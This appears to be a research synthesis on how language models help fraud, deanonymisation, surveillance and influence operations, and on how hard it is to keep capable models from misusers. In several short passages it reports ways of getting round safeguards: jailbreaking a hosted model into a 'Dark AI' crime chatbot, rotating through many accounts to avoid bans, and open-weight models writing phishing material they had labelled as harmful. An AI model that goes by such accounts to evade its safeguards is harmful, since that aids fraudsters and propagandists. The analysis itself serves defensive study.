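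Open-weight models can do this work too. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews, without names, about real people who had once answered questions on Reddit, and had agents try to identify them with up to ten web searches each. The five best configurations, including two with the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, each named the right person 47% to 48% of the time.

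Older models did much worse. On 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash each got 97%, while Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from April 2025 with about 400 billion parameters, got 43%. Finding a stranger on the open web seems to take more ability than guessing his age or writing him a phishing email.

Stored data also becomes easier to exploit as models improve. In 2006, AOL published users' search histories with their names removed. For *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. A Gemini agent with web access identified ten of the users, and the researchers confirmed the names from public sources. Some people had searched for help with illness, debt or family crises, and 20 years later those searches can be linked to their names.

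### Crude rules in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, were acting on automated flags years before ChatGPT existed. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform pools data about people in the region and flags those it classes as potentially threatening. Researchers for Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) obtained the app that connects officers to the platform and worked out from its code what the police were looking for.

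Much of the system was crude. It flagged people as suspicious if they used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided their neighbours or drove a car registered to somebody else. The app then sent officers to investigate, and they questioned people and typed in what they learned. The authorities sent some of the people flagged to political education camps. According to Human Rights Watch, 13 million Turkic Muslims were living under the wider crackdown.

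The code doesn't show how many flags were wrong, and it isn't clear what "wrong" would mean. If the government decides that avoiding the neighbours is suspicious, everyone who does so is correctly flagged.

Xinjiang is the clearest evidence that a repressive government can use a very inaccurate system. It is also evidence against a large uplift from language models, since simple rules and a lot of officers were enough. Unlike rules about electricity use, a model can read ordinary writing, such as a sarcastic post or a long private chat, but officers would still have to visit people in person.

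### Requests for monitoring tools

OpenAI has caught people using ChatGPT for work connected with surveillance. Its October 2025 threat report, quoted in IT Brew (2025), describes a user, possibly in China, who wanted help with project plans and promotional material for a "social media listening tool", supposedly for a government client. Other accounts also asked for help designing or advertising such tools, but OpenAI didn't find them using its models for the monitoring itself.

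OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a much bigger effort, a campaign to silence critics in China and abroad. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports about it. Judging by those reports, the campaign had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers. Much of its work was propaganda. In a separate case, accounts probably based in China asked ChatGPT for information about people in the United States and the locations of federal buildings.

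These cases show that people want such tools, but give little evidence of how well they work. In both the 2025 case and the campaign against critics, people used ChatGPT for the paperwork. OpenAI learned about the locally run models only because somebody also used ChatGPT to edit his reports, so its investigations can't show how often governments use open-weight models to read people's posts.

### Democratic governments

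Democratic governments also use AI to sort through personal data. Because intelligence agencies disclose very little, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes only that they can probably use AI to map relationships, track movements and identify targets. The organisation, which campaigns against surveillance, also says that British law exempts the agencies from many of the rules on AI.

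US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to monitor "all social media activities" in real time, according to documents obtained by the Christian Science Monitor and researchers at Berkeley. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the government has sought contractors to write daily summaries of "negative references to ICE". The stated purpose is to identify threats to the agency's work.

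A daily summary of thousands of posts can tolerate errors even in a country with strong courts, because one misread joke hardly changes it. Accuracy becomes important once officials act against a particular person, who can then challenge them in court. Courts protect him less if he never finds out why officials took an interest in him, and they do nothing for people who stop posting because they think they are being watched.

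### Data may matter more than the model

With enough data, an old algorithm does as well as a language model at identifying people in anonymous data. Ko and colleagues repeated a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix film ratings, in which the attacker knows roughly how someone rated a few films and tries to pick out that person's record from 1,000 others. When the attacker knew eight ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 99% of the time and the 2008 algorithm 98% to 99%. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and the algorithm 56% to 60%. Claude 4.5 did worse than the algorithm, at 53%, so a language model doesn't always help even when data is scarce.

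Wen and Li found that the hard part was finding the right web page. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the agents identified them 91% of the time, and even Llama 4 Maverick did so 80% of the time. But the best configuration's searches returned the name for only 53% of the interviews.

Governments have other ways to identify the person behind an account. A state that makes platforms register users under their real names doesn't have to guess who they are. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that American agencies can legally buy much of what they need. If someone has used a social media account even once to log in to a delivery service, commercial data may tie that account to a name and perhaps a home address.

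Deanonymisation by language model should therefore most help people who can neither demand such records nor afford to buy them, such as a stalker looking for a former partner's new account. He has only one target, and for a few dollars he can get a name or two and check them himself.

He may also settle on the wrong person. In Wen and Li's tests, when the right name was in the search results but an agent chose someone else, it named a specific, unrelated person 82% of the time.

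## Influence operations and the returns to model size

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shift what a public believes or does. It uses a model mainly to write, whereas a government that watches its population uses one mainly to read. A scammer can make money if one person in a thousand believes him, but a propagandist usually has to sway many people, so he has more reason to want a very persuasive model.

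### Single messages

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested how much model size matters for persuasion. They had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues, then asked each of 25,982 Americans for their opinion on one issue. Some had first read a message by a model, some a message by a human researcher, and some nothing.

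Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, such as Qwen1.5-7B, persuaded people about as well as the human researchers and the frontier models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

The researchers then looked for what made the larger models more persuasive on average. Length, readability, and moral or emotional language didn't reliably predict a model's persuasiveness. The only reliable predictor was how well the model had done the task, which they scored out of three for writing coherently, staying on the topic and arguing for the right side. Models that scored two or less persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer made a significant difference.

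This suggests that a model needs a minimum level of ability to persuade, after which its persuasiveness levels off. Below the minimum, a model rambles or argues for the wrong side, and readers are unmoved. Better models write coherently for the assigned side more often, until they do so every time and can improve no further in this respect. The frontier models of 2024 had already reached that point.

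The evidence for the minimum is better than the evidence for the plateau. The curve Hackenburg and colleagues fitted to their data never flattens completely. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 2.9 percentage points, so a model of 300 billion parameters scores 4.7 points above one of 7 billion, a large gap when a typical model shifts opinion by 5.8 points. Some small models did much better than the curve predicts, but each model had at most about 1,100 readers, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also hadn't planned the coherence analysis in advance.

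A human operator can discard messages that are too weak to use. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* with GPT-3, a model from 2020. When a person improved the instructions and removed articles that missed the point, the remaining articles could be as persuasive as real covert propaganda.

### Conversations

Size seems to matter more reliably when a model talks to people. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Across models, each tenfold increase in the computing used for training added 1.59 percentage points to the persuasive effect.

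Several other changes made as much difference as size, or more.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the replies of two open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
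| Fine-tuning two open-weight models on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed only in their post-training. The newer one also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be much larger.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, shifted opinion by about 6 points on its own and by about 9, level with the older GPT-4o, when a second model, called a reward model, chose its replies. Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies for each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1.59 points, gaining those 3 points from more compute alone would take nearly 80 times as much.

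But the reward model, which chose every reply, was a version of GPT-4o. The whole system therefore isn't really a small model, and anyone who copied it exactly would need an OpenAI account. An open-weight model might choose replies just as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

The training data would also be hard to get. The reward model learned from 56,283 conversations in which the researchers had measured how far people changed their minds. At nine minutes each and £12 an hour, the participants' time alone would cost about £100,000, which is affordable for a state but not for most amateurs. Fine-tuning Llama to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations didn't require a second model, but it didn't work.

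### Newer models

Models have since become more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text. As recently as December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between models and humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with laypeople, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more.

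The models' advantage seems to come from how fast they write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' speed and message length, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

That leaves room for small models, which also write far faster than any debater. Small models get more facts wrong, but this may not matter much to a propagandist. People in the experiment could hardly tell when their partner was making things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

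However, the researchers didn't include a small model, and neither did Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven leading models of 2025 on 19,145 people. On one immigration question, a conversation raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. (The video lasted at most a minute, so some of that difference may just reflect the extra time people spent on the conversation.)

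Among the newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, shifting opinion by 18.7 points on average, and Grok 4 was the least, at 11.8. Instructions made a larger difference for GPT-5, which shifted opinion by 20.4 points when told simply to persuade but by only 11 when told to rely on facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in 2025.

The newer experiments fit the earlier finding that post-training and instructions can matter as much as a large increase in size. They don't show whether a small model can persuade as well as a large one. The models in the debating experiment shifted opinion by 13.9 points, more than twice as much as Llama 3.1 8B did alone in 2025, but the conditions differed and small models have also improved since then.

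When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

Experiments can show that a model can persuade, but not what a propagandist gains by using one. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a real case, DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other outlets. Its output more than doubled and covered a wider range of subjects. When 880 people read articles from before and after the change, the study found no loss of persuasiveness.

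As in phishing, the model increased quantity. DCWeekly published more articles of about the same quality, and didn't need a model that wrote better than its staff. But the study compares a single site before and after it started using the model, so something else may have changed at the same time. The study also doesn't show that more people read the site.

One person can now run an influence operation. Anthropic describes a man in rural Bangladesh who wrote a program that prompted Claude to write fake news in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. He produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A second program scheduled the resulting videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. He chose the political side, the audience and a tone simple enough for villagers to follow, and he rotated through 29 Claude accounts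 to avoid detection.

Propagandists can also get text without a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank that claimed to be based in Israel and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the think tank's website. The website's articles were mostly copied from real academic work. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name.

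### Few readers

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 covers activity that stays on one platform and doesn't spread, while operations in category 4 have got their material into mainstream media. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign at the bottom of the scale, in which people in China posed as Americans angry that data centres were raising their electricity bills. Most of the posts got little or no response.

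| Operation | How it reached people | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about American data centres, from China (OpenAI) | Fake accounts on X | 1 |
| Election manipulation service aimed at Malaysia (Anthropic) | About 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site | 2 |
| Fake think tank, from Russia (OpenAI) | Small social media accounts, and Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | 3 (low) |
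| Posts for Rybar, a pro-Russian network (OpenAI) | Existing channels, the largest with 1.4 million subscribers | 3 (high) |
| Fake expert on African politics, from Russia (OpenAI) | News websites in Africa that published his articles | 4 (low) |

All five operations used leading companies' models, so writing quality is unlikely to explain why some did better than others. The most successful had access to an audience someone else had already built.

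Rybar's operators provided something close to a controlled experiment. They asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six different accounts on X posted one each. A tweet posted by an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one posted by an account with 827 followers got 57.

That is a difference of more than 2,600 times with the same model and prompt. If a frontier model's tweet persuaded twice the share of its readers that a small model's did, the choice of account would still matter over a thousand times more than the choice of model.

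The Chinese campaign to silence critics had the same problem on a larger scale. According to one of its status reports, a single unit made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. Teams in the same province had reportedly tried two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. A better model might have improved the posts, but few people were reading them.

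These cases support the sceptics, who say that influence operations are short of distribution and attention rather than text. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

Still, the cases are a biased sample, because a successful covert operation might never appear in a threat report. And the Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind.

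Getting people's attention is even harder for conversations, where better models have the clearest advantage. In the debating experiment, people talked for a median of 14 minutes because the researchers paid them to. At the same rate of £12 an hour, paying people for a million such conversations would cost £2.8 million. If the effect faded as it did in the experiment, their average agreement would be about two points higher on a 100-point scale several months later. A wealthy campaign might find that worthwhile in a close election, but it could hardly do this secretly.

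### Can AI accounts supply an audience?

A propagandist without followers could create thousands of AI accounts that follow, praise and argue with each other until a platform's ranking system treats their subject as popular and shows it to real people. Repeated text often exposed older networks of fake accounts. With a language model, each account can have its own style and opinions, and can answer strangers. Chen and colleagues suggest that flooding social media with AI-written content could have effects similar to those of conversation, but on a much larger scale.

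The Malaysian operation had some of this machinery. Its fake accounts behaved normally for a while before taking part in politics, and its software let the operators set the number of artificial views for each target. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. But Anthropic found no evidence that the operation had reached authentic communities.

A bigger attempt came just before the American midterm elections. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a new wave of Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation that imitates real news sites. More than 50 fake people posted on X over three days in October, and more than 1,000 other accounts quoted their posts in busy conversations about politics and sport. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, estimates that these accounts produced at least 150,000 quote-posts. Only about 38,000 were still visible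 on 10 October, because X had suspended many of the accounts. The individual posts got little response from real people.

Neither case is conclusive. The Doppelgänger accounts that spread the posts added no words of their own, so the case doesn't show whether accounts that post fluent, varied text would do better. Such accounts would be harder to detect by their text, but the operators would still have to register them, hide where they connect from and replace them when a platform removes them. A more persuasive model would help little with these tasks.

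So far, influence operations seem to work better when they use an existing audience than when they try to build their own. Anthropic found people at Russian state media using Claude to write and translate news, and some of what Claude wrote was broadcast. "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposed expert on Africa, had a byline on 53 online articles, although OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that invented journalists and a think tank.

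Search engines and chatbots may give propagandists another way to reach people who have never followed their accounts. Google has already indexed Doppelgänger's fabricated articles, and Alethea warns that chatbots could cite them when people ask about an election.

### Harm without persuasion

Some operations don't need to persuade anyone. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) report that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what people talk about. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who also worked on the DCWeekly study, have tracked made-up stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. People who search for such a story may not believe it, but they are thinking about whether the president is corrupt rather than about the war. Tests of how far a model shifts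 opinion would miss this effect.

Harassment requires even less model capability, because the audience may be a single person. According to the Chinese campaign's status reports, operators used more than 50 fake accounts against one pro-Taiwan user of X, posting hostile comments and sending terrorist images. They provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguing back and then reported his replies to X thousands of times. They also said they had created dozens of accounts in his name. In November 2025, X was restricting his account, and a search for his name showed the impostor accounts instead of his, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that the reports to X had caused this.

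## Why sufficient models are hard to keep from misusers

Keeping models away from the people who run these schemes might partly work against hacking. It mostly doesn't work against fraud and propaganda, because fraudsters and propagandists want the same kind of writing as everybody else and can download a model that is good enough.

### A scam email looks like an email

Small models sent fake conference invitations to German university staff. A real conference organiser might ask a model for the same email, based on the same public facts about the recipient. Only the sender's plans differ, and a filter that reads only the text can't detect them. Romance scams are hard to filter for the same reason, since a week of friendly chat looks innocent until somebody brings up an investment. That is probably why Meta's filter flagged so few of the romance-baiting conversations it was tested on.

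Filters do much better when a request reveals its purpose. Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026), in *GuardPhish*, collected 70,015 short requests, about half of them for phishing material, and had five open-weight models sort them. The models missed between 0.8% and 4% of the phishing requests. But many of those requests made their purpose obvious. One published example asks for a link to a "credential harvest landing page".

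The models also wrongly flagged 5% to 26% of the legitimate requests. Many of these were questions a defender would ask, such as how to recognise web addresses that imitate Amazon's.

Mishra and colleagues then trained dedicated filters, the best of which classified 98.27% of requests correctly. If one in 1,000 requests to a writing service were for phishing, and the filter were equally accurate on both kinds, it would flag about 18 legitimate requests for every phishing request it caught. The real ratio might be lower, because most ordinary requests look less like phishing than the ones in the study, but real criminals have a reason to make their requests sound innocent.

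A model that recognises a phishing request may still comply with it. Mishra and colleagues ran eight open-weight models offline and found that some correctly labelled up to 96% of phishing requests, yet wrote the material when given the same requests as instructions. The highest success rate was for phone scams, where up to 98.5% of requests produced usable material. A company hosting one of these models could filter requests before they reach it, but a criminal running his own copy has no reason to install a filter.

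### Thirteen times cheaper every year

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Their article summarises work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games.

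In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for four hundredths of a cent.

Other estimates, from earlier studies cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about a threefold to a thousandfold decline per year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Also, none of Roodman and Bye's tests involves writing a persuasive email.

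The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 4.7-fold a year. A fraudster who relies on old abilities gets only the slower decline, but he hardly needs further price cuts. The German phishing emails cost three cents each, including half a cent for web searches. If computing became 4.7 times cheaper, they would cost about one cent each, and his profit per email would barely change.

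Cheaper models make more difference to crimes that require a lot of reading. Searching the emails of 150 Enron employees for blackmail material would have cost Carlini and colleagues several thousand dollars. If the bill was $3,000, a 13-fold yearly fall in prices would cut it to about $230 after one year and $18 after two, or 12 cents per employee.

Nils Lehr objected in a comment on the article that AI companies run at a loss, so their investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices. Prices could rise again if the investors stopped covering the losses. This wouldn't affect someone who runs a downloaded model at home, since he pays only for his computer and electricity.

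### Files that nobody can recall

A company that hosts a model can quickly improve its safeguards, refuse a customer or switch the model off. It has less control once it has released the weights, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) explains. It can delete its own copy and ask download sites to do the same, but it can't delete or fix the copies on private computers. Releasing a version with better refusals protects only against people who choose to install it.

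The best downloadable (open-weight) models are also not far behind the best hosted ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

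Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, puts the average delay at four months for early 2026 and the delay for hacking at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. The private benchmarks may be the better guide, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

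Which figure is right makes no difference to the man with the fake invoices. The models in the German phishing experiment had all been available since January 2025 or earlier, and they were good enough. If every developer stopped releasing weights tomorrow, he could keep using the ones he has. The delay matters for crimes that need a model close to the best in the world.

Hardware also restricts access to the largest models far more than to small ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, its files would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of any gaming card. A 14-billion-parameter model compressed in the same way takes up 7 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming card.

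The models that people can run at home keep improving. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models overall by a year or less. If that still holds, a gaming computer can now run a model that scores about as well on benchmarks as the best models of late 2025.

### Leaving a skill out of the training data

Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before releasing it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. It removed the security material and tasks but kept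 the general coding tasks.

This approach suits an open release better than refusals do. A user who wants the missing skill has to supply the training material himself.

Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by asking two versions of the model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the skill survived, presumably because much of it comes with being good at code.

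Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7%, so a hacker who wanted a more capable model could download that one instead. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that advanced the overall frontier of hacking ability.

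Hacking suits this method well. Most users never need to write an attack on the Linux kernel, and a developer can find much of the material that teaches how. Leaving that material out doesn't seem to have ruined Kimi K3.1 Pro for programmers, since it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

Models learn to write fluently from ordinary text, so developers cannot remove the ability by filtering out harmful material. If a developer deleted every scam email from the training data, the model would still learn to write a polite invitation from the millions of genuine ones. Removing the ability would mean removing ordinary letters, advertisements and friendly conversation, and nobody would want to use the resulting model. Paying customers want the same coherence that made models persuasive in the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

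Deleting the scam emails from the training data might even do harm. People ask chatbots whether a suspicious message is genuine, and a model trained without examples of scams would probably give worse answers. The fraudster would lose little, since he already knows how his fraud works.

Voice cloning is more like hacking in this respect. Few people need to imitate a particular stranger, so a company can leave the feature out of its product without losing much. But several free voice-cloning programs are already in circulation.

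Specialised skills also reach downloadable models eventually. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't produce working attacks for the flaws it found in obscure Chrome extensions. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

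### What a hosting company can still do

Many criminals use hosted models anyway, so providers' safeguards can still hinder them. Hughes and colleagues found that people in the cybercrime underground had mostly adopted mainstream AI products rather than tools built for crime. Scam compounds likewise rely on ChatGPT. Hosted models need no setup and usually write better than models run on a home computer.

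Hughes and colleagues also report encouraging evidence that safeguards are helping to stop new forms of AI-assisted harm from growing. They partly credit saturation, where criminals compete for the same limited opportunities, so it is hard to say how much the safeguards achieve alone. Beginners are probably the easiest to stop, because someone who struggles with an AI coding tool is unlikely to run their own model when a hosted one refuses.

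A hosting company can also look at an account's whole history, which can reveal patterns that a filter checking one message at a time can't detect. A single flirtatious reply from the dating-app studio looked like one from any companion chatbot, but thousands of personas sending millions of messages in two weeks is much more unusual.

The company can then ban the account, which hurts the fraudster more the sooner it happens. At a 10% click rate, each unattended phishing email earns about 27 cents after costs. If a replacement account cost him $20, a ban after 10,000 emails would take less than 1% of his profit, while a ban within the first 70 would take all of it.

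He might also respond to a ban by switching to an open-weight model, which would work nearly as well for phishing. Switching would set him back more in a crime where the best hosted models have a real advantage, so bans are probably most useful against the more demanding kinds of misuse.

Resellers like the ones the dating-app studio used weaken bans further. They buy access to a hosted model and sell it on, which can hide the real user from the company hosting the model.

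Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the agency, hackers are using cheap open-weight models or access from illegal resellers. They combine these with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model run hacking tools by itself and that security teams originally built to test their own defences. Attackers reportedly used one such framework, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October.

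The NCSC says these frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and are cheap to run at scale. But it also says none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and their tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Hacking needs a more capable model than phishing does, but in both cases the main gain is saved labour.

The agency gave no count of the attacks. The frameworks are also easy to detect because they are noisy, so they may be overrepresented among attacks that victims notice and report. The NCSC adds that standard security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

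## What still limits the harm, and what the loss figures show

A fraudster who uses a good enough model to email fake invoices still needs a bookkeeper to believe one, a bank to let the payment through, and somebody's account to receive it. He then has to move the money on before the firm notices. A better text generator helps him convince the bookkeeper but helps little with the later steps.

Suppose his 3,000 emails persuade three firms to pay, but his bank closes the account after two payments. A model that persuaded six firms would earn him nothing extra unless he also had more accounts.

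### From the email to the money

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a case in which thieves fooled two victims but seem to have been short of bank accounts to receive the money. In March 2025, an elderly person in Missouri who was buying a property followed emailed instructions and wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner was also a scam victim and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI got the bank to freeze the account. A city government office in Oregon, tricked in a similar way, then sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank recognized theAccount and raised the alarm, and the sending bank recalled the money.

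In 2025 the FBI tried to stop 3,900 thefts like these, worth $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million (58%) of that money. That is a good result for those cases, but the frozen money was only about 3% of the losses people reported that year.

Cryptocurrency gives thieves a way around the banks. It featured in 84% of the losses to investment fraud, but in less than 3% of the losses to business email compromise, the FBI's category for frauds like the fake invoices. (A bookkeeper who gets a request to pay a regular supplier in cryptocurrency is likely to ask why.)

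Criminals can also hire people to launder the money. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks (Bloomberg Government, *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime*, 2026). A syndicate that uses such a network has less trouble cashing out, whether or not it uses AI.

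AI can help with one part of cashing out, which is opening accounts under false names. Many banks and exchanges check a new customer's face on camera. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that beating such a check with a deepfake costs about $20 and takes 30 minutes, and that it works against standard checks 58% of the time, which comes to about $34 per success. This requires a face generator, so a model that writes better emails would make no difference.

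Some thieves avoid accounts altogether, but they still need a courier to go to the victim's house and collect cash or gold. The FBI received about 725 complaints about gold couriers in 2025, with losses of $312 million, an average of about $430,000 per complaint.

### What criminals discuss

If AI were helping criminals at every stage of a fraud, they would probably talk about it at every stage. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked for such talk on Dread, a discussion forum on the Tor anonymity network. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities, dated February 2018 to January 2026, sorted the communities into six stages of fraud, and searched for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

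| Stage | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical tools and hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Getting stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Sharing techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forging identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out the fraud | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extracting and laundering money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Only 8 of the 1,102 AI mentions come from the last two stages, partly because those stages hold under 5% of the posts and comments. If people mentioned AI equally often everywhere, the last two stages would have about 52 mentions. But the hacking community accounts for most of the mentions, so the average rate of the other three stages is a fairer comparison. At that rate, the last two would have about 25, so AI comes up there roughly a third as often as in the rest of the fraud discussion.

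Posts in the laundering community also get more comments than those at any other stage, with a median of four. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that every laundering problem is different, or that people check their plans carefully because a mistake can freeze their money or expose them, but they can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, criminals there want a lot of advice, and they hardly ever mention getting it from a chatbot.

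For the last two stages, the users who discuss carrying out frauds are also mostly different from those who discuss laundering. Only 259 users posted about both, when chance alone would give about 892. Someone who uses a model well to find victims may therefore still need a specialist to launder the money.

Hughes and colleagues studied a much wider range of forums. They selected 97,895 discussions that touched on AI and began between November 2022 and December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely, and one researcher also went through more than 20,000 others.

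Much of the bulk work that criminals gave to AI earned very little per attempt. One popular method was selling e-books written by ChatGPT. Such schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and people still had to copy, edit and "humanise" the text. Some romance scammers complained that AI was hurting business, because lonely people now talked to chatbots instead and the rest had become more suspicious.

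Beginners preferred ready-made scripts to AI coding tools partly because they couldn't tell which part of the generated code had failed or how to ask the tool to fix it. Even people claiming to have developed one "Dark AI" product, a chatbot marketed for crime, wrote that it was nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT, built on a 6-billion-parameter model, and that anyone could do as well with a known jailbreak.

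Hughes and colleagues also found no market for AI services that automate cashing out or running networks of hijacked computers. They take this as evidence that such tools aren't yet useful, since people on these forums usually start selling whatever works.

AI coding tools improved a great deal in early 2026, so the researchers added data up to 10 July. Criminals had taken up Claude for coding in large numbers from January, much as ordinary programmers had. But they used it mainly for general programming, and beginners still complained that they got nothing useful out of it. Software is worth little if everyone can write it, and many people who announced that they had finished a project with AI then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Others reported falling prices for software work, and some fraudsters were topping up their income with low-paid manual jobs.

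Both studies count what people say, which is a poor proxy for what they do. A fraudster with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it, and one who uses ChatGPT every day may not think it worth mentioning. Discussion can even decline because a method works. Hughes and colleagues saw discussion of AI-written web articles peak early and then fall, which they think happened because people had worked out how to produce them.

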